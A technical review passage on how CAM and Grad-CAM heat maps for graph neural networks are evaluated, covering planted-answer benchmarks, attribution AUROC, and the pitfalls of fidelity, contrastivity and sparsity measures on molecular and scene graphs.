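Maps need a colour key because the same colour can mean different things, even within one paper. Pope and colleagues use red for low scores and green for high ones in photographs, where they show only the top five objects, but shades of blue for molecules. Sundararajan and colleagues use red for negative contributions in a retinal scan but for positive ones in text.

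### What authors should report

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM-type methods tended to do better when they explained probabilities, while methods based on integration did better with logits. It calls for authors to define their explanation setup clearly. For a CAM or Grad-CAM map of a graph, this means reporting:

- the graph representation, the trained weights, the readout, the head and the layer scored, and for Grad-CAM whether the gradients are averaged over nodes;
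- the output explained (a logit, a probability or a difference between logits) and whether the target is the predicted class or the true one;
- the signed scores before any clipping, along with the bias, the logit and any reference value subtracted from the channels;
- the scaling, and whether it applies to one class, one graph or the whole dataset, together with any threshold and the range of the colour scale;
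- the number of training runs, and how often the same nodes came out on top.

If a model has a mean or sum readout and a linear head, authors can remove much of this ambiguity by publishing the final activations and the output weights and biases for every class. Readers can then compute the signed map for any class, or the difference between any two, and choose their own scaling.

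## How well the maps recover nodes known to matter

Researchers can test a heat map by creating a task in which they know which nodes determine the label. They might label each molecule by whether it contains a benzene ring, train a network on those labels, and check whether the map highlights the ring's six atoms. Such tasks are useful because few people know which atoms the map should highlight in a real drug. But the test assumes that the network relies on the ring, and much of the dispute over these tests is about that assumption.

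### Attribution AUROC

*Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2018) introduced the usual measure, attribution AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen node from the planted answer scores higher than a randomly chosen node outside it, with ties counting as half. A perfect map gets 1, and random scores get 0.5 on average.

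Suppose the planted nodes in the path A–B–C–D are A and B, and the CAM scores are 4, 0, −2 and 2 as before. A scores higher than both C and D, while B scores higher than C but lower than D, so the attribution AUROC is 0.75. If we clip the negative score to zero, B ties with C and the AUROC falls to 0.625. If we instead add the same weights to both classes, which leaves every probability unchanged, the scores become 4, 4, 2 and 2 and the AUROC rises to 1.

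The measure depends only on the order of the nodes, so it can't detect whether the scores add up to the logit. It also penalises a correct map when the network has moved the evidence to other nodes. In the network that counts each atom's nitrogen neighbours, CAM gives the atoms of C–N–C scores of 1, 0 and 1. If the nitrogen is the planted answer, CAM gets 0, the worst possible result, and gradient times input gets 1, although both describe the same network correctly. A network could also collect all its evidence for a benzene ring in one of the ring's atoms. If every other atom scores zero, the other five ring atoms tie with the atoms outside the ring, and the result is 0.58.

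Some labels require a group to be absent. Atoms in such a group are evidence against the class and should have negative scores, so McCloskey and colleagues reverse the signs of their scores before computing the measure. If a molecule contains several copies of a group, they compute the measure for each acceptable answer and keep the best result.

### CAM and integrated gradients come out ahead

Several later studies build on the benchmark of Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues. In four of its tasks, a network classifies molecules by whether they contain (1) benzene, (2) a fluoride and a carbonyl, (3) an unbranched alkane and a carbonyl, or (4) an amine, an ether and benzene. The data contain equal numbers of molecules for every combination of present and absent groups, so a network can't succeed by detecting just one of them. In a fifth task the network predicts a quantity, and in three more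 it classifies nodes in artificial graphs with planted shapes.

The evaluation covered four kinds of network. The GCN uses only node activations in its messages, while the MPNN also uses bond information. Graph Nets add a global vector, and the graph attention network (GAT) weights each neighbour by learned attention. For each combination of network, method and task, the evaluation used the top 10% of 195 model configurations by predictive performance, all of which scored above 95%.

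CAM and integrated gradients had the highest attribution accuracy, with significant differences in 90% of pairwise comparisons. They also varied least between configurations, though only 37.5% of the comparisons of variation were significant. The GCN gave the most accurate maps on average. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues therefore recommend CAM with a GCN, integrated gradients where CAM doesn't apply, and their version of Grad-CAM as the third choice. They found Grad-CAM best for graphs whose nodes have no informative features.

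For this comparison, the researchers adapted the training data to suit integrated gradients. The method uses a blank graph as its baseline, so they added blank graphs, with positive and negative labels equally likely, to make the networks treat the baseline as neutral. Integrated gradients might give less accurate maps for a network trained without these graphs.

Attribution accuracy fell late in training, even when the network was not overfitting and its predictions on new molecules did not get worse. On some tasks, regularisation (penalties that discourage complicated solutions) also changed the accuracy of the maps without a matching change in predictions. This fits the earlier finding that networks can rearrange their activations while making the same predictions. Choosing when to stop training by predictive performance alone may therefore not give the best map.

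Untrained networks had chance-level attribution accuracy on average. For CAM, that average would be about 0.5 whether or not the maps depend on what the network has learned. This is because reversing the signs of all the output weights turns an accuracy of 0.8 into 0.2, and random initialization normally makes both sets of signs equally likely. The spread of results across untrained networks would be more informative.

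### Damaged networks and altered molecules

A useful map should become less accurate as the network's predictions get worse. To test this, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues shuffled the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training molecules, which produced networks ranging from good to useless. They measured how closely the ranking of the networks by predictive performance matched their ranking by attribution accuracy. CAM had the closest match overall. When they left out the erratic Graph Nets, the differences were significant in 94% of comparisons.

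They used the same measure in the experiment described earlier, in which increasing the overlap between groups P and Q led networks to detect the two together. CAM and integrated gradients tracked this shift most consistently, although only 48.8% of the comparisons were significant. This is stronger evidence than the ordinary accuracy test provides, because the researchers knew which shortcut they had encouraged.

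The stability test applied 10 small changes to each of 40 molecules per task, without touching the planted groups or altering the predicted class. Attribution accuracy stayed the same on average for every method, and CAM's accuracy varied least.

NeurIPS reviewers of the work by Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues questioned how far its conclusions would extend beyond molecules. One noted that attribution methods are sensitive to their settings, which the study kept fixed. Another doubted that splitting each edge's score equally between its two nodes gave accurate node scores. Both concerns seem fair, and the second applies to any network that stores evidence in its edges.

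### A gap between CAM and Grad-CAM that the formulas can't explain

*Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (Henderson, Clevert and Montanari, 2021) reran three of the tasks with modified versions of the same code. The table gives the average attribution AUROC over 80 trials. The three-group task involves an amine, an ether and benzene.

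| Scores | Benzene, GCN | Benzene, GAT | Three groups, GCN | Three groups, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.614 | 0.613 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.678 | 0.670 | 0.475 | 0.476 |
| Grad-CAM, all layers | 0.692 | 0.628 | 0.488 | 0.448 |
| CAM | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.621 | 0.691 |
| CAM, regularised network | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.646 | 0.699 |

Random scores exceed 0.5 on the benzene task, probably because many molecules have more than one ring and the measure keeps the best match. Grad-CAM is only slightly better than random on that task, and slightly worse than random on the three-group task.

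This gap is puzzling because, with a mean or sum readout and a linear head, CAM and last-layer Grad-CAM rank the nodes identically and so should have the same AUROC. The gap must come from how the software computed the scores. It may have applied Grad-CAM to activations that were processed further before the readout, or taken the gradient of a probability so close to 1 that the gradient was rounded to zero, which would leave all the atoms tied. In either case, these results are weak evidence against Grad-CAM as Pope and colleagues defined it.

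Henderson and colleagues were interested in regularisation and tested two penalties. One pushes the activation vectors of different atoms in a molecule to be at right angles to each other, which makes the atoms easier to tell apart. The other concentrates the output weights in a few channels. Together, the penalties improved most results slightly. Among the settings in the table, the largest gain was for all-layer Grad-CAM with the GAT on benzene, from 0.628 to 0.698.

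On CrippenLogP, the water–octanol task described earlier, all the methods did poorly. In Henderson and colleagues' tests, the correlation between CAM scores and the Crippen model's atom contributions, which serve as the correct answers, was only 0.27 for the GCN. They argue that the networks were learning measured solubility, which Crippen contributions only partly explain. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues, however, describe models that learn to predict the Crippen value itself, which suggests that they took only the molecules from the solubility data, not the measured solubilities. If so, the mismatch may arise because the networks predict the value by a different route from the Crippen rules, a possibility they mention themselves.

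### What chemists preferred

Henderson and colleagues also asked 15 medicinal chemists at Bayer to choose between maps of 24 molecules with poor solubility, high logD or a low melting point. The network was trained on data from ten laboratory assays covering 537,443 compounds. The chemists chose CAM maps from the regularised network more often than chance, but showed no detectable preference between ordinary CAM maps and random ones.

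Each "random" map, however, showed a randomly chosen channel of the regularised network rather than noise, and that channel may have picked out a sensible chemical group. This network also applied tanh between the readout and the output weights, so CAM's scores no longer added up to the prediction. If a channel has a mean of 3, for example, tanh is nearly flat and the gradient is about 1% of the output weight, but CAM still uses the full weight. This mismatch may have made the ordinary CAM maps worse.

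The chemists also liked maps that used only the channel with the largest output weight. With a single channel, tanh can't change the ranking of the atoms. These preferences don't measure attribution accuracy, since a chemist may prefer a map that matches textbook chemistry to one that describes the network correctly. The regularised network predicted slightly worse on most assays and much worse on one of the smallest.

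### Why another benchmark ranked the methods differently

Rao and colleagues favoured gradient times input and integrated gradients in the 2021 workshop version of their study, which appeared in a journal the following year. They used six datasets at three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, the task is to find a benzene ring or a three-membered ring. The middle level uses real measurements of liver toxicity and mutagenicity (the tendency to cause mutations) as labels. The reference answers are lists of chemical groups that chemists associate with each property, 12 for liver toxicity and 46 for mutagenicity. The hardest datasets use property cliffs, pairs of similar molecules with very different properties, where the map should highlight the part that differs.

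Only two of the four kinds of network that Rao and colleagues tested, the GAT and Graph Nets, also appear in the earlier benchmark. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues advise the most caution for these two, because most methods did worse on the GAT and the best method for Graph Nets depended on the task. If a network keeps evidence in bonds or a global vector, that evidence can still be traced to its source atoms by taking gradients back to the input, while CAM captures only what reaches the final node activations. Rao and colleagues likewise credit the direct link that input gradients make between input features and the prediction.

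The two studies also selected models differently. Rao and colleagues did no tuning, whereas the earlier study kept the best tenth of 195 configurations. Since regularisation and training time can change the maps without changing the predictions, this difference alone could change the ranking. Integrated gradients ranks near the top in both studies, so its performance seems to depend less on these choices than CAM's does.

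The results on the harder datasets are difficult to interpret because the networks predicted poorly. On the three-class liver task they were right 38% to 43% of the time, while always guessing the largest class would be right about 39% of the time across the whole dataset. Rao and colleagues report attribution accuracies of 0.835 to 0.938 on this task and conclude that the networks had detected the relationships, but networks that have barely learned a task can't provide much evidence for that. On the property cliffs, attribution F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, was only 0.104 to 0.294, and the researchers give the networks' poor predictions as one likely reason.

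*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) criticises several earlier comparisons for testing only one architecture, which makes it impossible to tell how the network affects the map. The study tests twelve explanation methods on eight architectures and six datasets. The disagreement between Sanchez-Lengeling and Rao supports testing several architectures, because a ranking from one set of networks may not hold for another.

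### Planted shapes in artificial graphs

*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) presents GraphXAI, a software library that generates artificial graphs for which the correct explanations are known. The library includes eight explanation methods, among them Grad-CAM but not CAM. On the node-classification tasks, Grad-CAM's explanations were the second most accurate on average, behind those of SubgraphX, which searches for an influential subgraph. No method did well on every measure.

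Agarwal and colleagues select the top 25% of nodes and calculate the Jaccard index, the number of nodes in both the selection and the planted shape divided by the number in either. In a graph of 20 nodes, the selection always has five, so if the planted shape is a triangle, even a perfect ranking scores only 3/5, or 0.6. The score therefore depends partly on how closely the fixed 25% matches the size of the shape. Attribution AUROC avoids this problem.

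Grad-CAM did well in Agarwal and colleagues' test but barely beat random scores on node classification in Kasanishi and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that Agarwal and colleagues explain each prediction within a subgraph around the target node. This stops Grad-CAM from giving high scores to nodes too far away to affect the prediction, which was probably its main problem in Kasanishi and colleagues' test.

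### When the network has learned something else

The main objection to all these tests is that a trained network may not use the planted answer. Agarwal and colleagues discuss several versions of this objection, drawing on work by Lukas Faber and colleagues. A label may have two sufficient explanations, of which the network has learned only one. A weak network may rely on something unrelated to either. Some planted answers are so easy to recover that choosing a random node or edge works, so recovering them is little evidence that a method is good.

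*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) gives an example from a popular test in which the planted shape is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. The square or the triangle alone usually led the network to the same correct prediction. A map that highlighted only the triangle would score lower, even if the network needed only the triangle. The paper proposes searching for the most compact shape that still produces the right prediction and using that as the answer, which requires extra computation for each network.

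McCloskey and colleagues showed that the problem occurs in molecular networks that predict almost perfectly. They made 16 rules from combinations of chemical groups and used integrated gradients to explain networks trained on each rule. For "fluoride and carbonyl", two kinds of network each had a predictive AUROC of 1.0, but their attribution AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.61. For "primary amine and ether and phenyl", the predictive AUROCs were 0.995 and 0.99, and the attribution AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.60.

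To test whether the method or the network was at fault, they altered the atoms that the maps had wrongly highlighted. One molecule contained all three groups of the amine rule, and the network gave it a probability of 0.97. Inserting a carbon between the amine and some highlighted rings left all three groups in place, but the probability fell to 0.20. For another rule, changing a highlighted carbonyl to a single bond lowered the probability from 0.97 to 0.018, although the molecule still satisfied the rule. They found at least one such failure for every rule without a high attribution AUROC.

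The maps had revealed real weaknesses in the network that ordinary test data missed, so in these cases the attribution was more trustworthy than the network. Similar weaknesses probably explain some of CAM's low score of 0.62 with a GCN on the three-group task, because Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues took their molecules from McCloskey and colleagues and the task uses nearly the same rule.

Comparing methods on the same network doesn't fully solve the problem. If the network uses a shortcut, a method that correctly highlights the shortcut can score lower than one that happens to highlight the planted group.

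### Networks with weights set by hand

In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) remove this ambiguity by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand, each to detect one chemical pattern without rings. A message passes along a bond only if the sending atom, the receiving atom and the bond all match the pattern. After up to seven layers, all of a node's channels are active only if the pattern is present around it. They tested each network on more than five million molecules without its pattern, as well as molecules with it, and found no errors.

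The benchmark tested seven methods, including plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but not CAM or Grad-CAM. CAM in its usual form wouldn't apply to the benchmark's networks, because they multiply a node's channels together instead of adding them with fixed weights.

Each network had two readouts that detect the same pattern. One multiplies the channels at each node and takes the maximum over the nodes. The other applies the same logic, but its output can't exceed 1. Integrated gradients had a perfect attribution AUROC on every tested positive molecule for only one of the 14 patterns with the maximum readout, but for 11 with the capped readout. Plain gradients and gradient times input instead did well with the maximum readout and very poorly with the capped one.

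The capped readout is flat once it detects the pattern, so its gradient is zero. This is the saturation problem described earlier, which integrated gradients is designed to avoid. With the maximum readout, the gradient goes to only one copy of the pattern, so the other copies get no attribution.

The same calculation suggests that Grad-CAM's map would be blank under the capped readout, because all the gradients at the last layer are zero. Under the maximum readout, gradient-times-activation would highlight only the node that supplied the maximum. That map would correctly describe the last step, but it would get a low attribution AUROC because the planted answer includes every atom of the pattern.

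Even with a known network, integrated gradients sometimes failed. For one pattern, it gave imperfect rankings in about 15% of cases. For another, Matuszek and colleagues built a second network that makes the same predictions on real molecules but does redundant calculations involving neighbouring atoms. On this network, integrated gradients spread credit to atoms outside the pattern. The two networks can differ on the artificial inputs that integrated gradients uses between the blank graph and the molecule.

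Matuszek and colleagues strongly advise against using the benchmark to rank methods. Their networks show that a failure can happen and why, but trained networks work differently and may fail more or less often.

### Molecules with nothing to find

A map should also highlight no atoms in a molecule that lacks the pattern in question. Proszewska and colleagues test this with the outlier rule mentioned earlier. They extend the range between the lower and upper quartiles of the atom scores by 1.5 times its width on each side. The map passes only if every score falls within the extended range.

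The best-known methods often fail on such molecules. On the most accurate kind of network tested, integrated gradients passed on 39% of them and plain gradients on 51%, averaged over the seven tasks. When the pattern was present, both ranked the right atoms highly, with an attribution AUROC of 0.85. PGMExplainer, which fits a statistical model to the effects of altering nodes, passed on 98% of the molecules without the pattern but ranked atoms less accurately when it was present, with an AUROC of 0.76.

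The researchers also checked for shortcuts by replacing the planted atoms with carbon while keeping the original labels. The F1 score fell from 99.8% to 0% for boron and from 99.9% to 0.9% for phosphorus, so these networks depended on the right atoms. For the structures that often give false positives in drug screening, the score fell only from 94.0% to 39.6%, so the network may also have used other features. The researchers did not run this check on the ring tasks.

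CAM and Grad-CAM are not among the 16 methods in the benchmark, so how well they would do on it is unknown. The outlier rule might penalize clipped maps. If ReLU sets the scores of more than three quarters of the atoms to zero, both quartiles are zero and any positive score counts as an outlier, even 0.0001. The rule ignores scale by design, so it can't distinguish a negligible highlight from a strong one. A fair test of CAM would use the signed map and report the size of the highlighted scores.

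### Pairs of molecules that differ in one fragment

Chemists often replace one fragment of a molecule and keep the rest, so they need a map that explains the resulting change in a property. Ji tested how well maps do this for the 11 drug-related properties described earlier, using pairs of molecules with a shared core. The test compared MolLedger, Ji's own additive network, with Grad-CAM and three other methods applied to an ordinary network with a nonlinear head.

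The exactness gap is the absolute difference between the prediction and the sum of the atom scores, after subtracting a baseline prediction if the method has one. Leakage is the share of the change in scores that falls on the core. If the core's total changes by 0.6 and the fragment's by 0.4, leakage is 0.6. The atom that joins the fragment to the core counts as part of the fragment because its surroundings have changed. Ji also compared the change in the fragment's scores with the measured change in the property. The difference between them is the fragment error in the table.

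| Method | Gap, logD | Leakage, logD | Fragment error, logD | Gap, permeability | Leakage, permeability | Fragment error, permeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolLedger | 0 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 3.72 |
| LIME | 0.78 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.32 | 0.33 | 3.18 |
| WISP | 3.12 | 0.31 | 2.85 | 3.06 | 0.53 | 2.03 |

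LIME hides random sets of atoms and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. WISP replaces each atom with other elements and averages the change in the prediction.

Grad-CAM's gap for logD is almost three times the network's average prediction error of 0.40. A similar gap appeared in the earlier example with the head ReLU(e_1 − 1.5), where the scores added up to 2 but the output was 0.5. Grad-CAM in effect extends the slope at the molecule to zero, past the point where the head goes flat. WISP's gap was larger than Grad-CAM's on all 11 properties and LIME's was larger on eight, so Ji's description of Grad-CAM's gap as "extremely large" needs context.

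Grad-CAM also had the highest leakage on every property, but its fragment error was lower than those of the other three methods on 10 of the 11. Integrated gradients may have had higher fragment error partly because the two molecules usually have different blank baselines, and a difference between the baselines belongs to neither the fragment nor the core. So a small exactness gap for each molecule doesn't guarantee a good explanation of the difference between the two. Leakage isn't always a mistake, since a new fragment can change how the core behaves.

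Ji also checked whether atoms with a relevant chemical property ranked higher than other atoms. Ji calls this measure concordance, but it is the same as attribution AUROC. For hydrogen-bond donors, which hinder a drug's passage into cells, MolLedger got 0.94 and Grad-CAM got 0.54. But Ji had trained MolLedger to match related chemical scores. Without that training it got 0.66, so the training accounted for most of its lead over Grad-CAM.

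Ji's individual examples are mostly the pairs with the largest change in each property, so they can't show how often each method succeeds. In the permeability pair, a methoxy group replaces a pyrimidine ring. Two nitrogens in the ring help a transport protein pump the drug out of the cell, so they should count against permeability. Grad-CAM got the direction of this effect wrong, while integrated gradients and LIME got it right.

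Grad-CAM did well at explaining clearance by human liver cells for two molecules. One has a flexible chain ending in an amine, which liver enzymes can break down, and the other has a rigid four-membered ring that is harder for them to break down. Grad-CAM gave positive scores to every atom in the chain and negative scores to every atom in the ring, as a chemist would expect. MolLedger wrongly gave the chain's amino group a negative score because it had learned to match a chemical property in which polar atoms count as reducing clearance.

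## What removing the highlighted nodes shows

Most real molecules have no known correct explanation to compare a map with, so researchers often remove the highlighted nodes and measure how the prediction changes. The result depends on how many nodes they remove, how they remove them and how the network handles the incomplete graph.

### Necessary and sufficient nodes

Removing the highlighted nodes tests whether the prediction needs them. Keeping only those nodes tests whether they are enough by themselves. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GraphFramEx*, measure both:

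Fid+ = share of predictions that change after removing the highlighted part

Fid− = share of predictions that change after removing everything else

The highlighted part is necessary if Fid+ is close to 1 and sufficient if Fid− is close to 0. Both measures compare the network's answer on the altered graph with its answer on the original graph. Amara and colleagues also give a version that compares both answers with the true label, for users who care more about the data than about the network.

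As in the earlier ring-counting example, a CAM score doesn't show whether a node is necessary or whether it is sufficient. Suppose a molecule contains two copies of a motif, each adding 1 to the logit under a sum readout. All other atoms add nothing, and the network predicts the class if the logit is positive.

| Network | Bias | Logit with both copies | Logit with one copy | Logit with neither |
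|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy is enough | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both copies needed | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

CAM gives each copy a score of 1 in both networks. In the first network, either copy alone is enough for the prediction, so removing one leaves the prediction unchanged. A test that removes one copy at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. In the second network, the prediction requires both copies. Removing all the highlighted nodes together avoids the problem with redundant copies, but it can't show which nodes mattered.

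### Pope and colleagues' experiment

Pope and colleagues removed all the highlighted nodes at once. Two of their five tasks used scene graphs, one to distinguish country from urban scenes and the other indoor from outdoor. They labelled the scenes by keyword, so "cow" or "sheep" marked a scene as country. The other three tasks were to predict whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier (BBBP), inhibits the enzyme β-secretase (BACE) or activates the estrogen receptor (TOX21). For each task they trained a network with three graph convolution layers, a mean readout and a softmax classifier. The networks' AUROC on test data ranged from 0.88 to 0.99.

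They scaled each graph's scores to sum to 1 over all nodes and both classes, then computed three measures:

fidelity = accuracy on the original graphs − accuracy after occluding every node that scores above 0.01

contrastivity = number of nodes highlighted for exactly one class / number highlighted for either class

sparsity = 1 − number of nodes highlighted for either class / number of nodes in the graph

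In the path A–B–C–D, the clipped map highlights A and D for class 1 and C for class 0. Each of these three nodes is in only one map, so contrastivity is 3/3, or 100%. Sparsity is 1 − 3/4, or 25%, because only B is in neither map.

The table gives the results. Contrastive excitation backpropagation is a variant meant to bring out what distinguishes the classes.

| Method | Fidelity, two scene-graph tasks | Fidelity, BBBP, BACE and TOX21 | Contrastivity | Sparsity |
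|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.19, 0.38, 0.53 | 0–1% | 0–14% |
| CAM and last-layer Grad-CAM | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.17, 0.36, 0.11 | 100% | 3–9% |
| Grad-CAM, mean of all layers | 0.26, 0.24 | 0.17, 0.38, 0.17 | 29–60% | 0–1% |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.12, 0.06 | 0.18, 0.38, 0.19 | 30–68% | 30–64% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.07, 0.04 | 0.18, 0.35, 0.12 | 73–97% | 31–76% |

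Pope and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was the best of these methods for moderate-sized graphs. For large graphs, where a map that highlights almost everything is little help, they suggested contrastive excitation backpropagation. They ruled out plain gradients for class-specific explanations because of their low contrastivity, although they had the highest fidelity.

They also describe Grad-CAM's fidelity as the second highest. This is roughly true on the scene graphs, but on the three molecular tasks last-layer Grad-CAM had the lowest average fidelity of the five methods, at 0.21, compared with 0.22 for contrastive excitation backpropagation and 0.37 for plain gradients. Contrastivity is therefore the main argument for using Grad-CAM on molecules.

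### Why contrastivity was almost 100%

Near-perfect contrastivity results largely from having two classes. Pope and colleagues don't derive this, but it follows from how they trained their networks.

Let p_c be the predicted probability of class c, and let t_c be 1 for the true class and 0 for the other. For one graph, the gradient of the softmax cross-entropy loss with respect to the output weight w_k^c is

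(p_c − t_c) e_k

where e_k is the mean of channel k. The two probabilities sum to 1 and so do the two labels, so the gradients for the two classes are exact opposites. As explained earlier, the sum of the two weights then keeps its random starting value, r_k, unless there is weight decay, and Pope and colleagues mention none. For every node n,

s_n^0 = −s_n^1 + Σ_k r_k F_(k,n)

Once training has made the CAM scores much larger than the last term, each node's scores in the two signed maps are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. ReLU keeps only the positive scores, so hardly any node appears in both maps.

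If we gave every node a random positive or negative score for class 1 and the opposite score for class 0, the clipped maps would also have a contrastivity of 100%. The maps of a network trained on shuffled labels would too, as long as its weights had moved far enough from their starting values. High contrastivity is therefore very weak evidence that a two-class map highlights the right nodes.

The way the scores are computed also explains the low contrastivity of plain gradients. Pope and colleagues set the negative entries of a node's gradient vector to zero and use the length of the resulting vector as the node's score. If a node's gradient is (1, −1) for class 1, it is about (−1, 1) for class 0, so the node scores about 1 for both classes. Each node in the scene graphs had 2,048 features, so almost every node will have some positive gradient entries, and therefore a nonzero score, for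 each class. Keeping the signs, as gradient times input does, would separate the classes.

Averaging Grad-CAM over layers lowers contrastivity because each layer's negative scores are set to zero before the averaging, so a node that favours different classes at different layers appears in the maps for both classes.

Contrastivity is more informative with three or more classes than with two. A node's scores still sum to nearly zero across the classes, but two classes can highlight the same node, for example when its scores are 2, 1 and −3.

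### Why so few nodes were left out

The mirror-image relationship also explains the low sparsity. If a node's score for one class is clearly negative, its score for the other is clearly positive, so a node stays out of both maps only if its scores are close to zero. In a molecule of 29 atoms, the average share of the total score is about 0.034, so an atom falls below the 0.01 threshold only if its share is less than about 30% of that average. CAM's sparsity of 3% to 9% means that almost every node was in the map for at least one class.

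The worked example in Pope and colleagues' *Supplementary* shows a BBBP molecule in which CAM highlights 14 of 29 atoms, a sparsity of 52%. The average sparsity for that task was only 6%, so most of these maps are probably less localised than the example.

### Fidelity rewards removing more

A method can get high fidelity by highlighting more nodes. On the molecular tasks, plain gradients had a sparsity of 0.2% to 0.3% and a contrastivity below 1%. If all three measures used the same threshold, each class's map covered more than 99% of the atoms. The fidelity test then removed nearly the whole molecule, so a method that highlighted every atom would have had about the same fidelity.

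The CAM maps barely overlapped and together covered 91% to 97% of the nodes, so each covered a little under half on average. On BACE, the maps from contrastive excitation backpropagation each covered about a quarter of the atoms, but the method's fidelity was 0.35, close to 0.36 for CAM and 0.38 for plain gradients. The method may have identified the influential atoms more efficiently, or the network may fail after losing any quarter of a molecule. Removing the same number of random atoms would help distinguish these explanations, but Pope and colleagues report no such baseline.

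Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that an explanation that includes the whole graph trivially gets the best score on both Fid+ and Fid−. They say their own improved measures don't solve this. Researchers usually address the problem by comparing methods at the same explanation size.

Changing the threshold doesn't equalise the sizes. In *Exploring Explainability Methods for Graph Neural Networks*, Patel and Sahni (2022) tested CAM, Grad-CAM and two other methods on images of handwritten digits. They divided each image into about 75 patches of similar pixels, joined neighbouring patches to form a graph, and classified it with a graph attention network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every layer, had the highest fidelity. As they raised the threshold, its fidelity stayed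 high, while that of CAM and Grad-CAM fell.

Patel and Sahni attribute this to guided backpropagation finding the patches that matter most. But if most of its scores were close to 1, raising the threshold would have spared few patches and still removed more of the image than with the other methods. A plot of fidelity against the number of patches removed would show whether guided backpropagation was better.

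### How the network handles a damaged graph

The graph convolution network described earlier has no biases in its graph layers, so blanking every input feature makes all the final activations zero. The logits then equal the biases of the head, and every molecule gets the same prediction. If that prediction is "inactive", blanking enough atoms will reverse "active" predictions but may never reverse "inactive" ones, however accurate the map is.

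The prediction can also change simply because the altered graph is unlike the training data. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that removing atoms or bonds can break the rules of valency and produce a molecule that can't exist.

Tests of sufficiency have the same problem, and it is often worse. Zheng and colleagues point out that in the mutagenicity dataset MUTAG, the standard explanation is a nitro group with only two bonds, while the training graphs are whole molecules. *GInX-Eval* (2023) gives an example in which the explanations of a toxic molecule lie closer to the network's representations of non-toxic molecules. An explanation could therefore contain the right atoms and still fail the sufficiency test.

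Removing edges doesn't always do this much harm. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted half the edges of four large node-classification graphs. Many message-passing networks remained fairly accurate, while methods that use only the graph's structure lost almost 10 percentage points. But random deletion spreads the damage evenly, whereas a fidelity test may remove a whole region. Small molecules also have less redundancy than citation networks, so they are probably more vulnerable.

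### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

As the C–N–C example showed, blanking an atom's features and deleting the atom can have opposite effects. Pope and colleagues say only that they "occluded" nodes, which could mean either.

Even removing a single edge is ambiguous. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish deleting the edge from silencing the message it carries. Suppose a layer gives each of a node's three neighbours a weight of 1/3. If we delete two of the edges, the layer recomputes the weights and gives the remaining neighbour a weight of 1, whereas silencing the two messages leaves that weight at 1/3.

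The two operations have identical effects if a layer adds up its messages and the weights don't depend on which edges are present. This holds for the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which gives all neighbours equal weight, but not for attention networks or the graph convolution layer that Pope and colleagues used. In those, deleting one node's contribution can amplify the ones that remain. For example, if the graph convolution layer is applied to the path A–B–C–D, deleting the edge between B and C raises the weight that B gives to A from 0.41 to 0.5, and the weight it gives to itself from 0.33 to 0.5.

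To see how much this matters, Di Mauro and colleagues made two versions of integrated gradients, one based on deletion and the other on silencing, and tested each under both kinds of removal. In nine of the 11 usable combinations of a dataset with a graph convolution or attention network, each version produced the larger drop in the logit under the kind of removal it was built for. A method can therefore win a fidelity comparison partly because it was built for the kind of removal the test uses. On the nine GIN combinations, the two kinds of removal gave the same results to within about 0.00001, as the theory predicts.

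The result also depended on whether the output measured was the logit or the probability. For one combination of dataset and network, silencing the edges that GNNExplainer ranked highest lowered the logit more than deleting them did, but deleting them lowered the probability more. Di Mauro and colleagues didn't test CAM or Grad-CAM, but deleting a node also deletes its edges, so the same ambiguity applies to tests of node scores.

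### Proposed repairs

Researchers have tried to make removal tests fairer, but of the four approaches below, only GraphFramEx included Grad-CAM in its experiments.

Zheng and colleagues reduce the damage by removing a small random part of the explanation at a time. In their experiments, they removed each edge of the explanation with a 10% chance, repeated this 50 times and averaged the change in the prediction. Their version of the sufficiency test keeps the explanation and about 90% of the other edges.

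They tested these measures on planted shapes and on molecules from MUTAG. They took the known correct explanation, deleted some of its edges and added unrelated ones, then calculated each measure's rank correlation with the number of edits. A good Fid+ measure should fall steadily as the explanation gets worse, giving a correlation of −1. Ordinary Fid+ had a positive correlation in four of the eight combinations of dataset and network. The robust version's correlation was between −0.99 and −1 in seven combinations, but it failed completely in the eighth.

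This is good evidence that gentler removal gives a more reliable ranking, at least if the networks used the planted answers. But gentler removal doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If a molecule has two interchangeable motifs and the explanation contains only one, removing a tenth of that motif will probably change the prediction even less than removing all of it.

Amara and colleagues keep the ordinary tests but combine them in a characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. With equal weights, the formula is

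2 × Fid+ × (1 − Fid−) / (Fid+ + 1 − Fid−)

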